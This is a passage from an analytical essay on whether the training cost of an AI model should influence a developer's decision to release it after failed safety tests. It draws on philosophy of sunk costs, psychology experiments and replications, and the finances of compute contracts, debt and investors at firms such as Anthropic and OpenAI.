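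Some researchers give years of their lives to a model, and their managers can reasonably want something good to come of that. But on Kelly's view, the sacrifice should help to achieve its purpose. If the researchers wanted to build something safe and useful, a dangerous release would achieve that only by luck, and if it led to disaster, their work would have helped to cause the harm.

Let R be the value of redeeming the researchers' work, which the developer gets only if no disaster follows. At a 25% risk of disaster, release is worthwhile if 0.75 × (10 + R) exceeds 10, so R would have to be above roughly 3.3, or a third of the commercial gain. This assumes that withholding the model redeems none of the work. R would have to be higher if the work went into a later, safer model, as it might well do.

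Doody (2020), also a philosopher, raises a different problem for Kelly in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. Someone might buy an opera ticket to make herself go whatever her mood, or to have the option of going if she feels like it. Doody thinks redemption could explain why the first buyer feels she should go, but doubts that it explains why the second does, since she never planned to go regardless of her mood. A training run followed by safety tests is like the second purchase. The developer intended to release the model only if it proved safe, so withholding a model that fails is part of the original plan.

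Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) defends a similar but more cautious view than Kelly's. It accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment is not sunk while we can still change its significance. That significance is roughly what the investment contributes to our excellence as agents who pursue goals over time and respond to reasons. By that standard, ignoring a failed test seems a poor way to improve the investment's significance.

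### Spending as a way to bind oneself

Nozick gives the example of a person who wants to see more plays but knows she will feel like staying at home when the evening comes. She buys the tickets in advance, although she could get them at the door, because she knows she will hate to waste them. Her dislike of waste helps her resist a temptation she would regret giving in to. Nozick says we might be wise to refuse a pill that cured us of honouring sunk costs.

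Nozick explains temptation by the way people value a reward less when it is far off. Just before a small, early reward arrives, its value can briefly rise above that of a larger, later one. Nozick suggests that we should usually side with the preference a person holds for most of the time, before and after the temptation. The weeks before a planned launch could be a period of temptation for a developer, and its managers' judgement from a year earlier might be a better guide.

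If managers hate waste, an expensive training run pushes them towards releasing the model. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to use this tendency on other people. He wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed, because with enough steel and concrete in the ground "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call such reasoning compelling but irrational. The Prindle Institute (2022) notes that buying a ticket can also persuade a doubtful friend that you will really go. Similarly, rivals who expect developers to honour sunk costs may take a very expensive run as a sign that a release is coming, and be slow to believe any promise to withhold the model.

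Nozick gives some reason to think that a developer could use the same device to bind itself to withhold models. He argues that the more effort someone has put into keeping a principle, the more she loses by breaking it, since if she can't keep this one after so much effort, she is unlikely to keep another. A developer that had already withheld several models at a real cost would have more to lose by making an exception than one that had only published a policy.

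Nozick himself raises one difficulty, which he credits to the philosopher Susan Hurley. She asks whether people will honour a cost if their only reason for paying it was to make themselves honour it later. Money that a company spends only to bind itself may therefore have little effect on its later decisions, so the spending should also buy something useful, such as better tests or a secure way to use withheld models internally. A second difficulty is that, if managers respond to the amounts involved, a few million dollars' worth of testing is a weak counterweight to a training run that cost hundreds of millions.

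*Nozick on Sunk Costs* (Steele 1996) defends the economists' rule against Nozick, arguing that only avoidable, and therefore future, costs matter. Doody takes Steele's objection to be largely that Nozick shows the benefits of being a person who honours sunk costs, but that these benefits are not a reason to go to the theatre on the night. Nozick had already tried to answer a similar objection. He accepted that the consequences of keeping or breaking a principle lie in the future, but said that they differ as much as they do only because people are known to honour sunk costs.

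This disagreement matters little to a developer, because a future penalty is a better way to discourage the release of a model that failed its tests. If the developer had to forfeit 2 for such a release, its release limit would fall from 20% to 16%, even if its managers ignored sunk costs completely.

### Hiding a lost bet

Doody asks why people who no longer want to go to the opera feel they should still use the ticket they bought, but feel no need to wear a rented raincoat on a sunny day. He answers that going to the opera hides the mistake of buying the ticket, because nobody else can tell that they would rather have stayed in, while wearing the raincoat wouldn't hide the mistake of renting it, because everybody can see that it isn't raining.

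Doody says people want to hide "diachronic misfortune", which means ending up worse off than they would have been had they chosen differently earlier. It can happen to someone who has reasoned perfectly, but it makes them look unlucky, unpredictable or bad at judging evidence. Because people depend on others choosing to work with them, he expects them to have come to value telling a plausible and flattering story of their lives for its own sake. If they do, it can be reasonable to act on that concern, as long as nothing else outweighs it.

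The obvious objection is that Doody's argument doesn't make past spending itself a reason. If unused opera tickets exploded, going to the opera would be rational, but not because of the money already spent. Doody replies that the spending is much more closely connected to the reason for going in his case, because the spending itself makes staying at home look like a mistake. If "honouring sunk costs" means something narrower than this, he says, then probably nobody does it.

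A manager who approved a training run could feel the same pressure. Withholding the model would show that the run had turned out badly, and releasing it might hide that for a while. Doody's account predicts that the pressure will be strongest when the test results are secret, and that it will disappear once everyone knows the model failed, as with the raincoat. He cites several studies in which the sunk-cost effect became much weaker once it was clear to both participants and experimenters that investing further was worse than never having started, though he calls the evidence scant. If he is right, publishing safety results would remove one motive for a bad release.

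The motive can justify only so much, because the reputation it protects is mostly the manager's own, while the danger falls on other people. Concealment also fails in the case that matters most, since a disaster would expose the bad bet to everyone. Doody concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose main aim is to make money, and Nozick allows that ignoring them may be the right rule for maximising profit. The case for heeding past spending is therefore weakest for a developer that releases models purely to earn a return.

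### Conditions for a model that has failed its test

Past spending can give a developer a good reason to release such a model if at least one of these is true:

- The developer can't pay for a repair or a replacement, nobody will lend it the money, and the risk is still below the limit for a company with no alternative (20% in the example).
- Its earlier safety work produced specific evidence that the test raised a false alarm, and it has no time to run a better one.
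- Dropping the project would damage its reputation more than releasing a model that failed, allowing for the chance that the test results get out.
- People made sacrifices for something that this release would probably achieve and a later model could not.

Past spending can also be a reason to withhold a model, if the developer has previously accepted real losses to follow its release rules, or if it has paid for repeated repairs whose failure suggests that the fault can't be fixed.

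## How responsibility, loss and near-completion sway decision-makers

When none of those conditions holds, a developer should ignore what its model cost to train. People often find that hard, and psychologists have offered three main explanations: people want to justify choices they made themselves, they dislike accepting a loss or wasting money, and they like to finish what they have nearly finished. Researchers have tested each explanation, mostly by asking students or online volunteers to imagine a business decision. Some of the most famous results have turned out to be less reliable than their reputation suggests.

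### Responsibility for an earlier choice

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company whose profits were falling. Some first chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should get an extra $10 million, while the rest read that another executive had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, showing either that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept declining, or the reverse. Finally, everyone divided another $20 million between the divisions, and Staw measured commitment by the amount given to the originally chosen division.

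Staw's students gave more money to the chosen division after bad results than after good ones, and those who had made the choice themselves and seen it fail gave the most. After good results, it made little difference who had chosen. Staw explained this by self-justification. An executive who inherited the decision has nothing to defend, but one who backed the wrong division herself can either admit the mistake or put in more money and hope that a recovery will prove her right.

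If this carried over to AI, a failed safety test would make the executive who approved the training run keener on the model.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated Staw's experiment with nearly identical materials. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data, and ran it online in 2018 with 400 American participants. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants allocated to the originally chosen division.

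| Results of the chosen division | Participant had chosen it | Somebody else had chosen it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 | 2.47 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 | 1.42 |

As in the 1976 study, people gave more money to a division they had picked themselves. But bad results made them give less. Even those who had chosen a failing division gave it only 42% of the new money and the rest to the other division.

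Self-justification also predicts that responsibility should matter most after bad results, but here the gap was, if anything, larger after good ones. The test of whether the two gaps differ gave F = 1.20 (p = .273), and chance alone tends to produce values near 1. Staw's data gave F = 5.56 (p = .019). The gap of 1.42 after bad results is uncertain. Judging by Dhanda and colleagues' comparisons of other pairs of groups, it is about twice its standard error, which is borderline after allowing for testing several pairs.

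The effect of responsibility was at least as large among people whose choice had gone well and who had nothing to justify. This makes it hard to accept Dhanda and colleagues' view that the effect supports self-justification. A simpler explanation is that people pick a division because they think it is better, and some of them continue to think so. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2009) had already identified a preference for the initial decision as one cause of escalation.

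Other attempts to repeat the experiment have been even less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), translated Staw's text into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. They found no sign of escalation, and participants invested more in whichever division looked more promising. Unlike Staw, they didn't ask people who had made the first choice to write down their reasons for it. An executive who has signed a memo in favour of a training run is closer to Staw's students, who had to justify their choice in writing, so the Polish result may understate how attached she is to the run.

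Białek and colleagues also list earlier studies with mixed results. Escalation appeared in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as a failed replication and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed.

Wong and Kwong (2007) proposed instead that responsible people persist because they fear the regret they would feel if they gave up and then learned that they would have succeeded. Dhanda and colleagues tested this on 568 people, who imagined a $10 bet on whether a bus would come soon. Some had made the bet themselves and others had taken it over from a friend. Only some would learn whether the bus had come if they withdrew. Neither difference had a measurable effect on their willingness to continue, although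 both had substantial effects in the original experiments.

The answers about regret may explain this. Among people who would learn the outcome either way, those who had made the bet themselves expected more regret than those who had taken it over, both if they withdrew and the bus then came (5.50 against 4.70 on a ten-point scale) and if they carried on and it didn't (7.32 against 6.10). The first kind of regret is a reason to carry on, and the second is a reason to withdraw. The executive who approved a training run might likewise feel worse than a newcomer about shelving a good model, and also about releasing a dangerous one.

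Feedback could also matter because a developer that withholds a model may never learn whether it would have been safe. Zeelenberg and colleagues (1996) reported that people took a risky gamble more often when they would find out its result whatever they chose, presumably because they would then know if they had missed a win. By this reasoning, managers should be fairly comfortable withholding a model, at least until a rival releases a similar one without trouble. Dhanda and colleagues repeated this experiment too, with 441 people, and 79% took the safer gamble, with no reliable difference between the feedback conditions.

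### Losses, waste and budgets

Past spending can also sway people when they have no decision to defend. In an example that Arkes and Blumer adapt from the economist Richard Thaler, one man has won a ticket to a football game and his friend has paid $12 for one. When a blizzard begins, the winner decides to stay home, but his friend wants to go so as not to waste the $12.

Thaler explained such cases with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risky choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. If the friend already feels the loss of his $12, the misery of the storm adds less to his pain than it would on its own. Similarly, a gambler who is well behind hardly minds losing a little more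 and would love to win it all back. Arkes and Blumer cite a 1956 study of a racetrack where long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors were behind.

The theory can be applied to the developer in the earlier examples, which gains 10 from a release that goes well, loses 40 in a disaster and has no other use for the model. In their 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x feels like x^0.88 and a loss of x feels like −2.25 × x^0.88. Suppose that a manager still measures everything from the company's position before it paid the training cost C. Withholding then feels like a loss of C, a good release like a gain of 10 − C, and a disaster like a loss of 40 + C. She will release the model if

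(1 − q)(10 − C)^0.88 − 2.25 q (40 + C)^0.88 > −2.25 C^0.88

where q is the risk of disaster. Solving for q gives the highest risk she will accept.

| Training cost she has not yet written off | Highest risk she will accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% |
| 4 | 18.4% |
| 8 | 22.8% |

A manager who ignores sunk costs and weighs gains and losses equally would accept a 20% risk of disaster in every row. One who weighs losses more heavily accepts less risk, because a disaster is a very large loss, but she is more willing to release the model if she hasn't written off the money spent on training. At a training cost of 4, she accepts almost seven percentage points more risk than if she had written it off, though still less than the first manager. At 0.5, which is closer to what frontier runs seem to cost, the difference is just over one point.

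This is only an illustration, and it leaves out how people distort probabilities. According to prospect theory, people give extra weight to losses that are certain. This pushes them towards release, because withholding the model makes the loss of its training cost certain. But people also give too much weight to small probabilities, so a 5% risk of disaster may frighten them more than it should.

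Prospect theory doesn't explain why people find losses so painful. Arkes and Blumer thought it was because to stop investing is to admit that the earlier money was wasted. They asked students to imagine having two identical ready meals, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and being able to eat only one. Two students chose the $3 meal, 21 chose the $5 meal and 66 had no preference. In another scenario, a bankrupt competitor offered a printing company a much better press for $10,000. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When it had just spent that money on a press of its own, only 43 of 81 did. For the same reason, a developer might be slow to replace a model it has only just finished.

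In Arkes and Blumer's best-known experiment, the first 60 people to buy 1982–83 season tickets at the Ohio University Theater were randomly assigned to pay the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 discount group. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, which did not differ reliably.

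This study is weaker than its fame suggests. Arkes and Blumer had to exclude six buyers who came as couples, which left 54. The difference in the first half of the season passed the usual 5% threshold only because they tested only for an effect in the direction they had predicted, and the price had no reliable effect across the whole season. Buyers who had saved $2 also behaved just like those who had saved $7, which is odd if larger outlays influence people more. If the effect was real, it had worn off after about six months. That delay would not help a developer that decides on a release within weeks of the final training run, but it might help one that holds a model for a year.

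A question about skiing trips has a different problem, which is that some students probably assumed a $100 trip must be better than a $50 one, whatever the question said. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, that the two clashed, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. More than half (33 of 61) still chose Michigan. But when other students read that they had won a free trip to either place, with the same prices and the same preference, 44 of 86 also chose Michigan, even though they had spent nothing in that version.

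Arkes and Blumer gave the original ski question to three more groups to see whether studying economics helps. About a third of each group chose Michigan, including a class that had covered sunk costs that term.

In Arkes and Blumer's most influential scenario, students played the president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing the plane. Another group read that an employee had proposed starting such a project with the last $1 million of the research funds, and only 10 of 60 approved. Arkes and Blumer worried that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they raised the sum to $10 million for a third group, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

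When Arkes and Blumer described the company in the third person, 37 of 58 students would finish the plane and 2 of 37 would start it. Telling students they were the president strengthened the sunk-cost effect, but it remained large among those who were only giving an opinion. An adviser or board member with no stake in the original decision might still want to see the money used.

Past spending may also change what people believe. Students who read that the project was 90% complete put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those who read that it had not begun. Arkes and Blumer didn't know whether this optimism led people to continue or came after they had decided to. The seven-point difference is too small to explain their decisions. Spending the last $1 million makes sense at a 41% chance if success is worth more than about $2.4 million, and at a 34% chance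 if it is worth more than about $2.9 million. The difference in beliefs would matter only to students who valued success between those figures.

Heath's budget account, in which people keep spending until a planned sum is gone, also fits the plane scenario. The company had set aside that last $1 million for the plane, so a president who sticks to budgets would spend it. The two theories' predictions differ once the budget is gone, which matters for overspent training runs. Prospect theory predicts that someone deep in losses will gamble more, while Heath expects her to stop, perhaps even when spending a little more would pay for itself.

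Later experiments have separated the effect of past spending more cleanly from other influences. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated work by Soman (2001), who had found that people are swayed by money they have already spent but mostly disregard time. Participants imagined entering a competition with a design for either a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump. Both designs needed the same resources to finish, and last year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine. In this scenario, some participants had already put money or time into the rocket engine, and others had put in nothing. The table shows how many chose the rocket engine.

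| Resource and study | Nothing spent | Already spent on it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, Soman | 24.0% | 55.1% | 31.1 |
| Money, replication | 10.9% | 31.0% | 20.1 |
| Time, Soman | 19.0% | 20.4% | 1.4 |
| Time, replication | 7.1% | 34.5% | 27.4 |

The replication had 821 participants, about four times as many as Soman's study. Money again had an effect, about two-thirds as large as in the original, and this time so did time. In another scenario, about a theatre ticket and a rock concert, money had a much stronger effect than time in both studies, so the comparison between the two resources remains unsettled. About two-thirds of the people who had spent money or time on the rocket engine still abandoned it.

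Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, replaced the imaginary spending with hard mental arithmetic. Participants decided whether to invest in small projects, which meant solving a problem. A project then had a stated 40, 50 or 60% chance of success, whether or not their answer was right. In some projects, they learned after the first problem that they would have to solve another. People were much more willing to solve that second problem than to solve one for a project they had not begun, although the work and the odds were the same. The effect appeared with 36 participants in the laboratory and again with 89 online.

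The comparison is not perfectly fair, because participants faced a second problem only on projects they had already agreed to start. When the remaining work was demanding, the larger of two previous efforts swayed participants more than the smaller one. This is one of the few direct signs that the amount already spent matters, not just whether anything has been spent.

Some experiments have found the reverse of the sunk cost effect. Białek and colleagues describe a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios but did the opposite in a task where they had to act. Most research on escalation uses hypothetical scenarios, so its findings may not hold when people have to act on their decisions.

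Sleesman and colleagues (2012) pooled the results of many studies and concluded that people escalate more when they have sunk more money or time into a project, when they are responsible for the initial decision and when the project is close to completion. People tend to escalate less when they have clear information about other uses for the money. Whether other people would evaluate the decision made little difference, which counts somewhat against Doody's idea that people honour sunk costs to hide a bad bet. Roth and colleagues (2015) did a meta-analysis of economic experiments and distinguished decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about investing more. Pooled results share the faults of the underlying studies, though, and the preregistered replications suggest that the early experiments tended to overstate the effects.

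### Being nearly finished

The plane scenario does not separate the effect of money spent from the effect of being nearly finished. The president asked to continue had spent $9 million and was 90% of the way to a finished plane, while the president asked to start had spent nothing and built nothing. Students may have wanted to finish the plane because it was nearly done, and might have felt the same if getting that far had cost very little.

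Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the money already spent on a project independently of how close it was to completion, so that some people read about a project that had cost a great deal and was still far from finished, and others about one that had cost little and was nearly done. People's willingness to continue depended mainly on how complete the project was. Once that was accounted for, the money already spent made little difference. Moon (2001) used the same approach and found that each factor had its own effect, so the two studies agree about completion but disagree about money already spent.

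Part of the attraction of a nearly finished project is sensible. Suppose two projects have each spent $9 million, and one is 90% complete while the other is 10% complete. At the same rate of spending, the first needs another $1 million and the second another $81 million. Anyone would rather finish the first, solely because its future costs are lower. An experimenter who wants to measure a pure completion effect must state the remaining cost and keep it equal, or participants will work it out from the percentages. Northcraft and Wolf (1984) made a similar point about projects with large up-front costs, in which a small final outlay often brings a large return.

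After this correction, people still seem to like finishing for its own sake. In Arkes and Blumer's plane scenario, that preference could lead to a bad decision, because the last $1 million would have bought a plane worse than one already on sale.

Bogdanov's arithmetic task controls for the work remaining, but not for the share completed. Participants who had solved one problem and participants starting a new project were both one problem from the end, but the first group had done half of the project and the second had done none of it. If people care about the share completed, that could account for some of the extra willingness. It can't account for the difference between large and small previous efforts, since both left the project half done.

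A developer would meet this effect most clearly before the final run ends. Suppose tests nine-tenths of the way through show that the model has acquired a dangerous ability. The developer could spend the remaining money elsewhere and would keep what the run has produced so far. Managers may well want to finish the run anyway, just to have a finished model. The remaining cost looks small next to what they have already spent, and completing the run does not commit them to releasing anything. But they would then have a finished model with a commercial launch ahead.

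### What carries over to a finished model

Experiments in which people put more money into a failing project are a poor match for the choice between releasing and withholding a model. The model may work extremely well. Its failure in a safety test may be unrelated to how well it will sell, or may even be a sign of how capable it is. Releasing it costs little more, while repairing it requires extra spending. The managers must decide how much risk to accept, and much of that risk falls on other people. None of the scenarios above involves danger to outsiders.

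Bogdanov and colleagues, like Roth and colleagues, distinguish utilisation decisions, such as whether to use a ticket, from progress decisions, such as whether to put more work into a project. Releasing a finished model looks mostly like a utilisation decision, since the developer has already paid for it. Repairing a model after a failed test is a progress decision. However, a developer that withholds a model with no salvage value forfeits everything it hoped to earn from it, whereas someone who skips a play loses only the ticket and can usually do something else with the evening. In that respect, withholding a model resembles abandoning an unfinished project.

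Staw's version of self-justification is a poor fit for decisions about releasing AI models. It depends on bad news raising people's commitment, but in the 2025 replication bad news lowered commitment by $3.08 million among participants who had made the first choice and by $2.03 million among those who hadn't. A milder attachment to one's own choice may carry over, since participants gave between 7 and 12 percentage points more of the budget to a division they had picked themselves. An executive who approved a training run might start out more favourable to the model than a newcomer, then respond at least as strongly to a failed test.

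Everyone in Staw's experiment read that the first investment was $10 million, so neither he nor the people who repeated his work tested whether a larger sum makes this attachment stronger. As far as their results show, an executive could be just as attached to a cheap model that she had approved.

The completion effect has a similar limitation, since a cheap run that is 90% done should tempt managers as much as an expensive one. It also largely ends once the model exists. Some managers, however, may see a trained but unreleased model as a project stalled just short of completion. The effect would then still push them towards release, perhaps at full strength. How managers see this is an empirical question, and companies could influence the answer by how they describe the end of a project to staff.

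Of the three explanations, aversion to loss and waste applies best to the release of AI models. Someone only has to feel that withholding the model would turn the training cost into a loss. The project doesn't have to be failing or need more money, and the person doesn't need an earlier decision of their own to defend. This is also the only explanation in which the amount spent itself sways the decision, so it is the one people have in mind when they worry about expensive models.

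Even so, there is little evidence that spending ten times as much makes the pull much stronger. Most of the experiments compare spending something with spending nothing. The theatre-goers who got $2 and $7 discounts behaved alike, and in Bogdanov's task the size of the earlier effort mattered only when the remaining work was hard. A manager may also judge the cost against the company's whole budget, or treat the training run as one of several bets and never count it as a separate loss. If the developer uses the withheld model internally, managers have less of a loss to feel.

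The most worrying possibility is that spending changes beliefs about safety. The students in the plane scenario raised their estimate of success by seven points. If developers' confidence in a model's safety rose by as much, they would judge a 24% risk of disaster to be 17%, which is below the 20% limit in the running example. They could then sincerely say that they had kept to the limit, without having become more willing to accept danger. But Arkes and Blumer asked about commercial success, where too much optimism does less harm. People who read a report on a dangerous ability might be less easily reassured.

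Another source of doubt is that the participants differ from executives. Undergraduates and online volunteers have little at stake, while executives have careers and company shares at stake, as well as experience of dropping projects. That experience might protect them from the sunk-cost effect, but a course in economics didn't protect Arkes and Blumer's students. Companies also tend to make large decisions in groups. Sleesman and colleagues found more escalation in groups with a strong shared identity, and people who have trained a model together for a year may have a very strong one.

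### An experiment on release decisions

There seems to be no published experiment in which people decide whether to release a finished but risky product and only the cost of making it varies. Researchers could build one fairly simply from the studies above.

Participants would run an AI company that has just finished training a model. All would read the same ambiguous test report and the same forecasts, with the gains and losses of the earlier examples. Half would learn that the run had cost 0.5, and the other half that it had cost 5 because faulty hardware had forced the company to repeat most of the work. This explanation is needed because the ski trips suggest that people otherwise take a high price as a sign of quality. Participants would also rate the model's quality, to check that the explanation worked.

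Each participant would estimate the risk from the test report and state the highest risk at which she would still release the model. Someone who is neutral about risk and ignores sunk costs would set that limit at 20%, whatever the run had cost. A higher limit after a more expensive run would point to an aversion to loss or waste, while a lower risk estimate would mean that the spending had affected beliefs. Both effects could occur together, and researchers couldn't tell them apart from a yes-or-no answer about release.

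To test the effect of responsibility, half of each group would first choose between two equally good training plans, as Staw's students chose between divisions, and the rest would take over from a predecessor. Because everyone in the first half would have to choose a plan, that half would not be skewed toward people who like to start big projects. To test the effect of near-completion, a separate version would present the test report when the run is 30% or 90% done and state the same remaining cost in both cases. Participants would decide whether to finish the run, and later whether to release the model.

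A fair test would also need the decision to affect other people. Participants could earn money from a successful release, while a disaster would take money from others in the study who had no say. This would show whether danger to outsiders weakens the sunk-cost effect, which none of the existing experiments can do.

A study would need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of responsibility in the 2025 replication, and roughly 375 in each group for an effect half that size. Researchers could realistically recruit that many online volunteers, but not that many executives who have taken release decisions. With a smaller number of experienced people, they could use Bogdanov's method and give each person dozens of models to judge, with costs, test results and forecasts mixed in random order. People who see many cases side by side may notice what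 the study is about and correct their answers, so it would be worth analysing the first few decisions separately.

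## Investors, compute contracts and the short life of a model

Managers with none of the biases found in those experiments could still want to release a doubtful model. They have suppliers to pay, investors who expect growth, and rivals who will soon sell something just as good. These are future costs and gains, so a rational developer would count them. If one of these pressures would be just as strong had the training run been free, it does not come from the cost of the run.

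### Bills that fall due either way

Anthropic rents computing power under multi-year contracts, which it had to disclose in a prospectus before listing its shares in November 2026. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, came to $895.4 billion at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) gives a slightly later total of $900.9 billion, about eleven times the company's yearly revenue at October's pace and 1,800 times the cost of a half-billion-dollar training run.

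Only part of the $900 billion is a fixed debt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that an earlier press estimate of $807 billion mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen. A leaked draft of the prospectus gave $518 billion over a decade, and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic would owe about 80% of that sum even if customers didn't use the capacity.

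The due dates of compute contracts matter as much as their total cost. Anthropic agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of at least $11 billion a year. It also rents chips from SpaceXAI, a rival developer, for up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that this deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Three months at that rate would cost about $9.3 billion, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimated in November that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

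Rent that a company must pay either way has no bearing on whether it should release a model, and neither does the cost of the training run, but what else the company could do with the chips does matter. Suppose a developer owes $6 billion for chips it set aside for a new model, and the model would earn $10 billion running on them.

| What the chips would do if the developer withheld the model | Gain from release (V) | Highest risk at which release pays |
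|---|---|---|
| Serve older models and earn 7 | 3 | 7% |
| Earn 5 in rent from another developer | 5 | 11% |
| Stand idle | 10 | 20% |

These limits assume, as before, that a disaster costs the developer 40 and that a withheld model is worth nothing. The rent of 6 does not affect these limits. A contract pushes a company towards release only if the chips would earn less with the model withheld.

Anthropic seems unlikely to have idle chips while it has more demand than it can serve. Its prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes that phrase in an economic model of how a laboratory should divide its chips, but it also cites a warning in the same filing that Anthropic may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly.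 The Observer article raises a related worry, that the capacity could arrive before the customers do. Withholding a model that people wanted to buy would be most expensive for a developer in that position.

Bills also matter if the company might be unable to pay them. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends largely on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under financing agreements. For now it has plenty of cash. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic (2026) then announced that it would sell 956 million new shares at $83 each, which would raise about $79 billion before fees.

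If withholding a model halved Anthropic's revenue for a year, the company would lose about $40 billion in revenue, or a fifth of that money, based on the annual rate of $81 billion in October reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). If compute spending kept quadrupling, though, it would reach about $160 billion a year by late 2027, and the same fall in revenue would be much more dangerous.

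OpenAI's finances look tighter than Anthropic's. It committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, and its revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in August (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI counts only its own cut of sales through cloud platforms, while Anthropic counts the full price. Even so, OpenAI held back a new model in late September after poor results in safety evaluations (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026), so large compute bills evidently don't make it impossible to withhold a model.

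Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge on notes and similar instruments it had issued to raise money. The notes convert into shares, so their value rose with the company's.

### Owners with little left to lose

Debt can distort a release decision even when everyone reasons correctly. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, showed how borrowing can lead a company's owners to take too much risk. Shareholders keep whatever is left after the lenders are repaid, and they lose only their shares if the company fails. A gamble that will probably ruin the company can therefore benefit its owners at the lenders' expense. Economists call this risk-shifting.

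Suppose a small developer's only asset is a finished model. The model is worth 10 if released safely and 3 if withheld, and the company must soon repay a debt of 8. If it withholds the model, the lenders take the 3 and the owners get nothing. If it releases the model safely, the lenders get their 8 and the owners keep 2. If the release ends in disaster, the owners again get nothing. The owners therefore favour release unless disaster is certain.

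The company as a whole should be much more careful than its owners. If a disaster costs it 40 and a withheld model is worth 3, it should release only when the risk is below 14%, as worked out earlier. At a risk of 50%, release is worth 1 to the owners, but the company as a whole has an expected loss of 15.

The lenders may not prevent this, because they have limited liability too. They get 3 for certain if the company withholds the model, or 8 if it releases the model safely. Assuming they get nothing after a disaster, they also prefer release at any risk below 62.5%. The company has 10 at most and can't pay for a loss of 40, so most of the damage falls on the victims of the accident. Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to foresee risk-shifting and to charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan, but terms that protect the lenders' 8 don't protect anyone else.

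Other assets, such as cash or an existing business, realign the owners' interests with the company's. In the table, the debt stays at 8 and the developer has such assets.

| Other assets | Owners' stake if the company withholds | If release goes well | After a disaster | Highest risk the owners accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | anything below 100% |
| 20 | 15 | 22 | 0 | 32% |
| 50 | 45 | 52 | 2 | 14% |

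Once the other assets reach 48 in this example, they can cover both the debt and the disaster, so the owners bear the whole loss and stop at 14%, as the company should.

Anthropic is at the safe end of this range. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders must see some chance of default. But the market valued the company at about $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading (Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha, *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading*). Two of its main compute suppliers are also shareholders. Alphabet, Google's parent company, holds nearly 10% and Amazon close to 11% (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026). If a gamble ruined Anthropic, they would lose both as suppliers and as shareholders, so they have less to gain from such a gamble than ordinary shareholders do.

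Risk-shifting is therefore mainly a danger at small developers with debts, or at a large one whose value has collapsed. The danger grows as a company's debts rise relative to its assets. An expensive training run adds to it only if the company borrowed to pay for the run or used up its savings.

### What investors expect to see

People who buy shares in an AI company are mostly paying for earnings it has not made yet. According to Observer, Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in the autumn, based partly on its own forecast that revenue would reach $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. The forecast was about four times its revenue at the time. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that the company ties customers' usage, and so its revenue, to new models. The company also told investors that a "continuous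 and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

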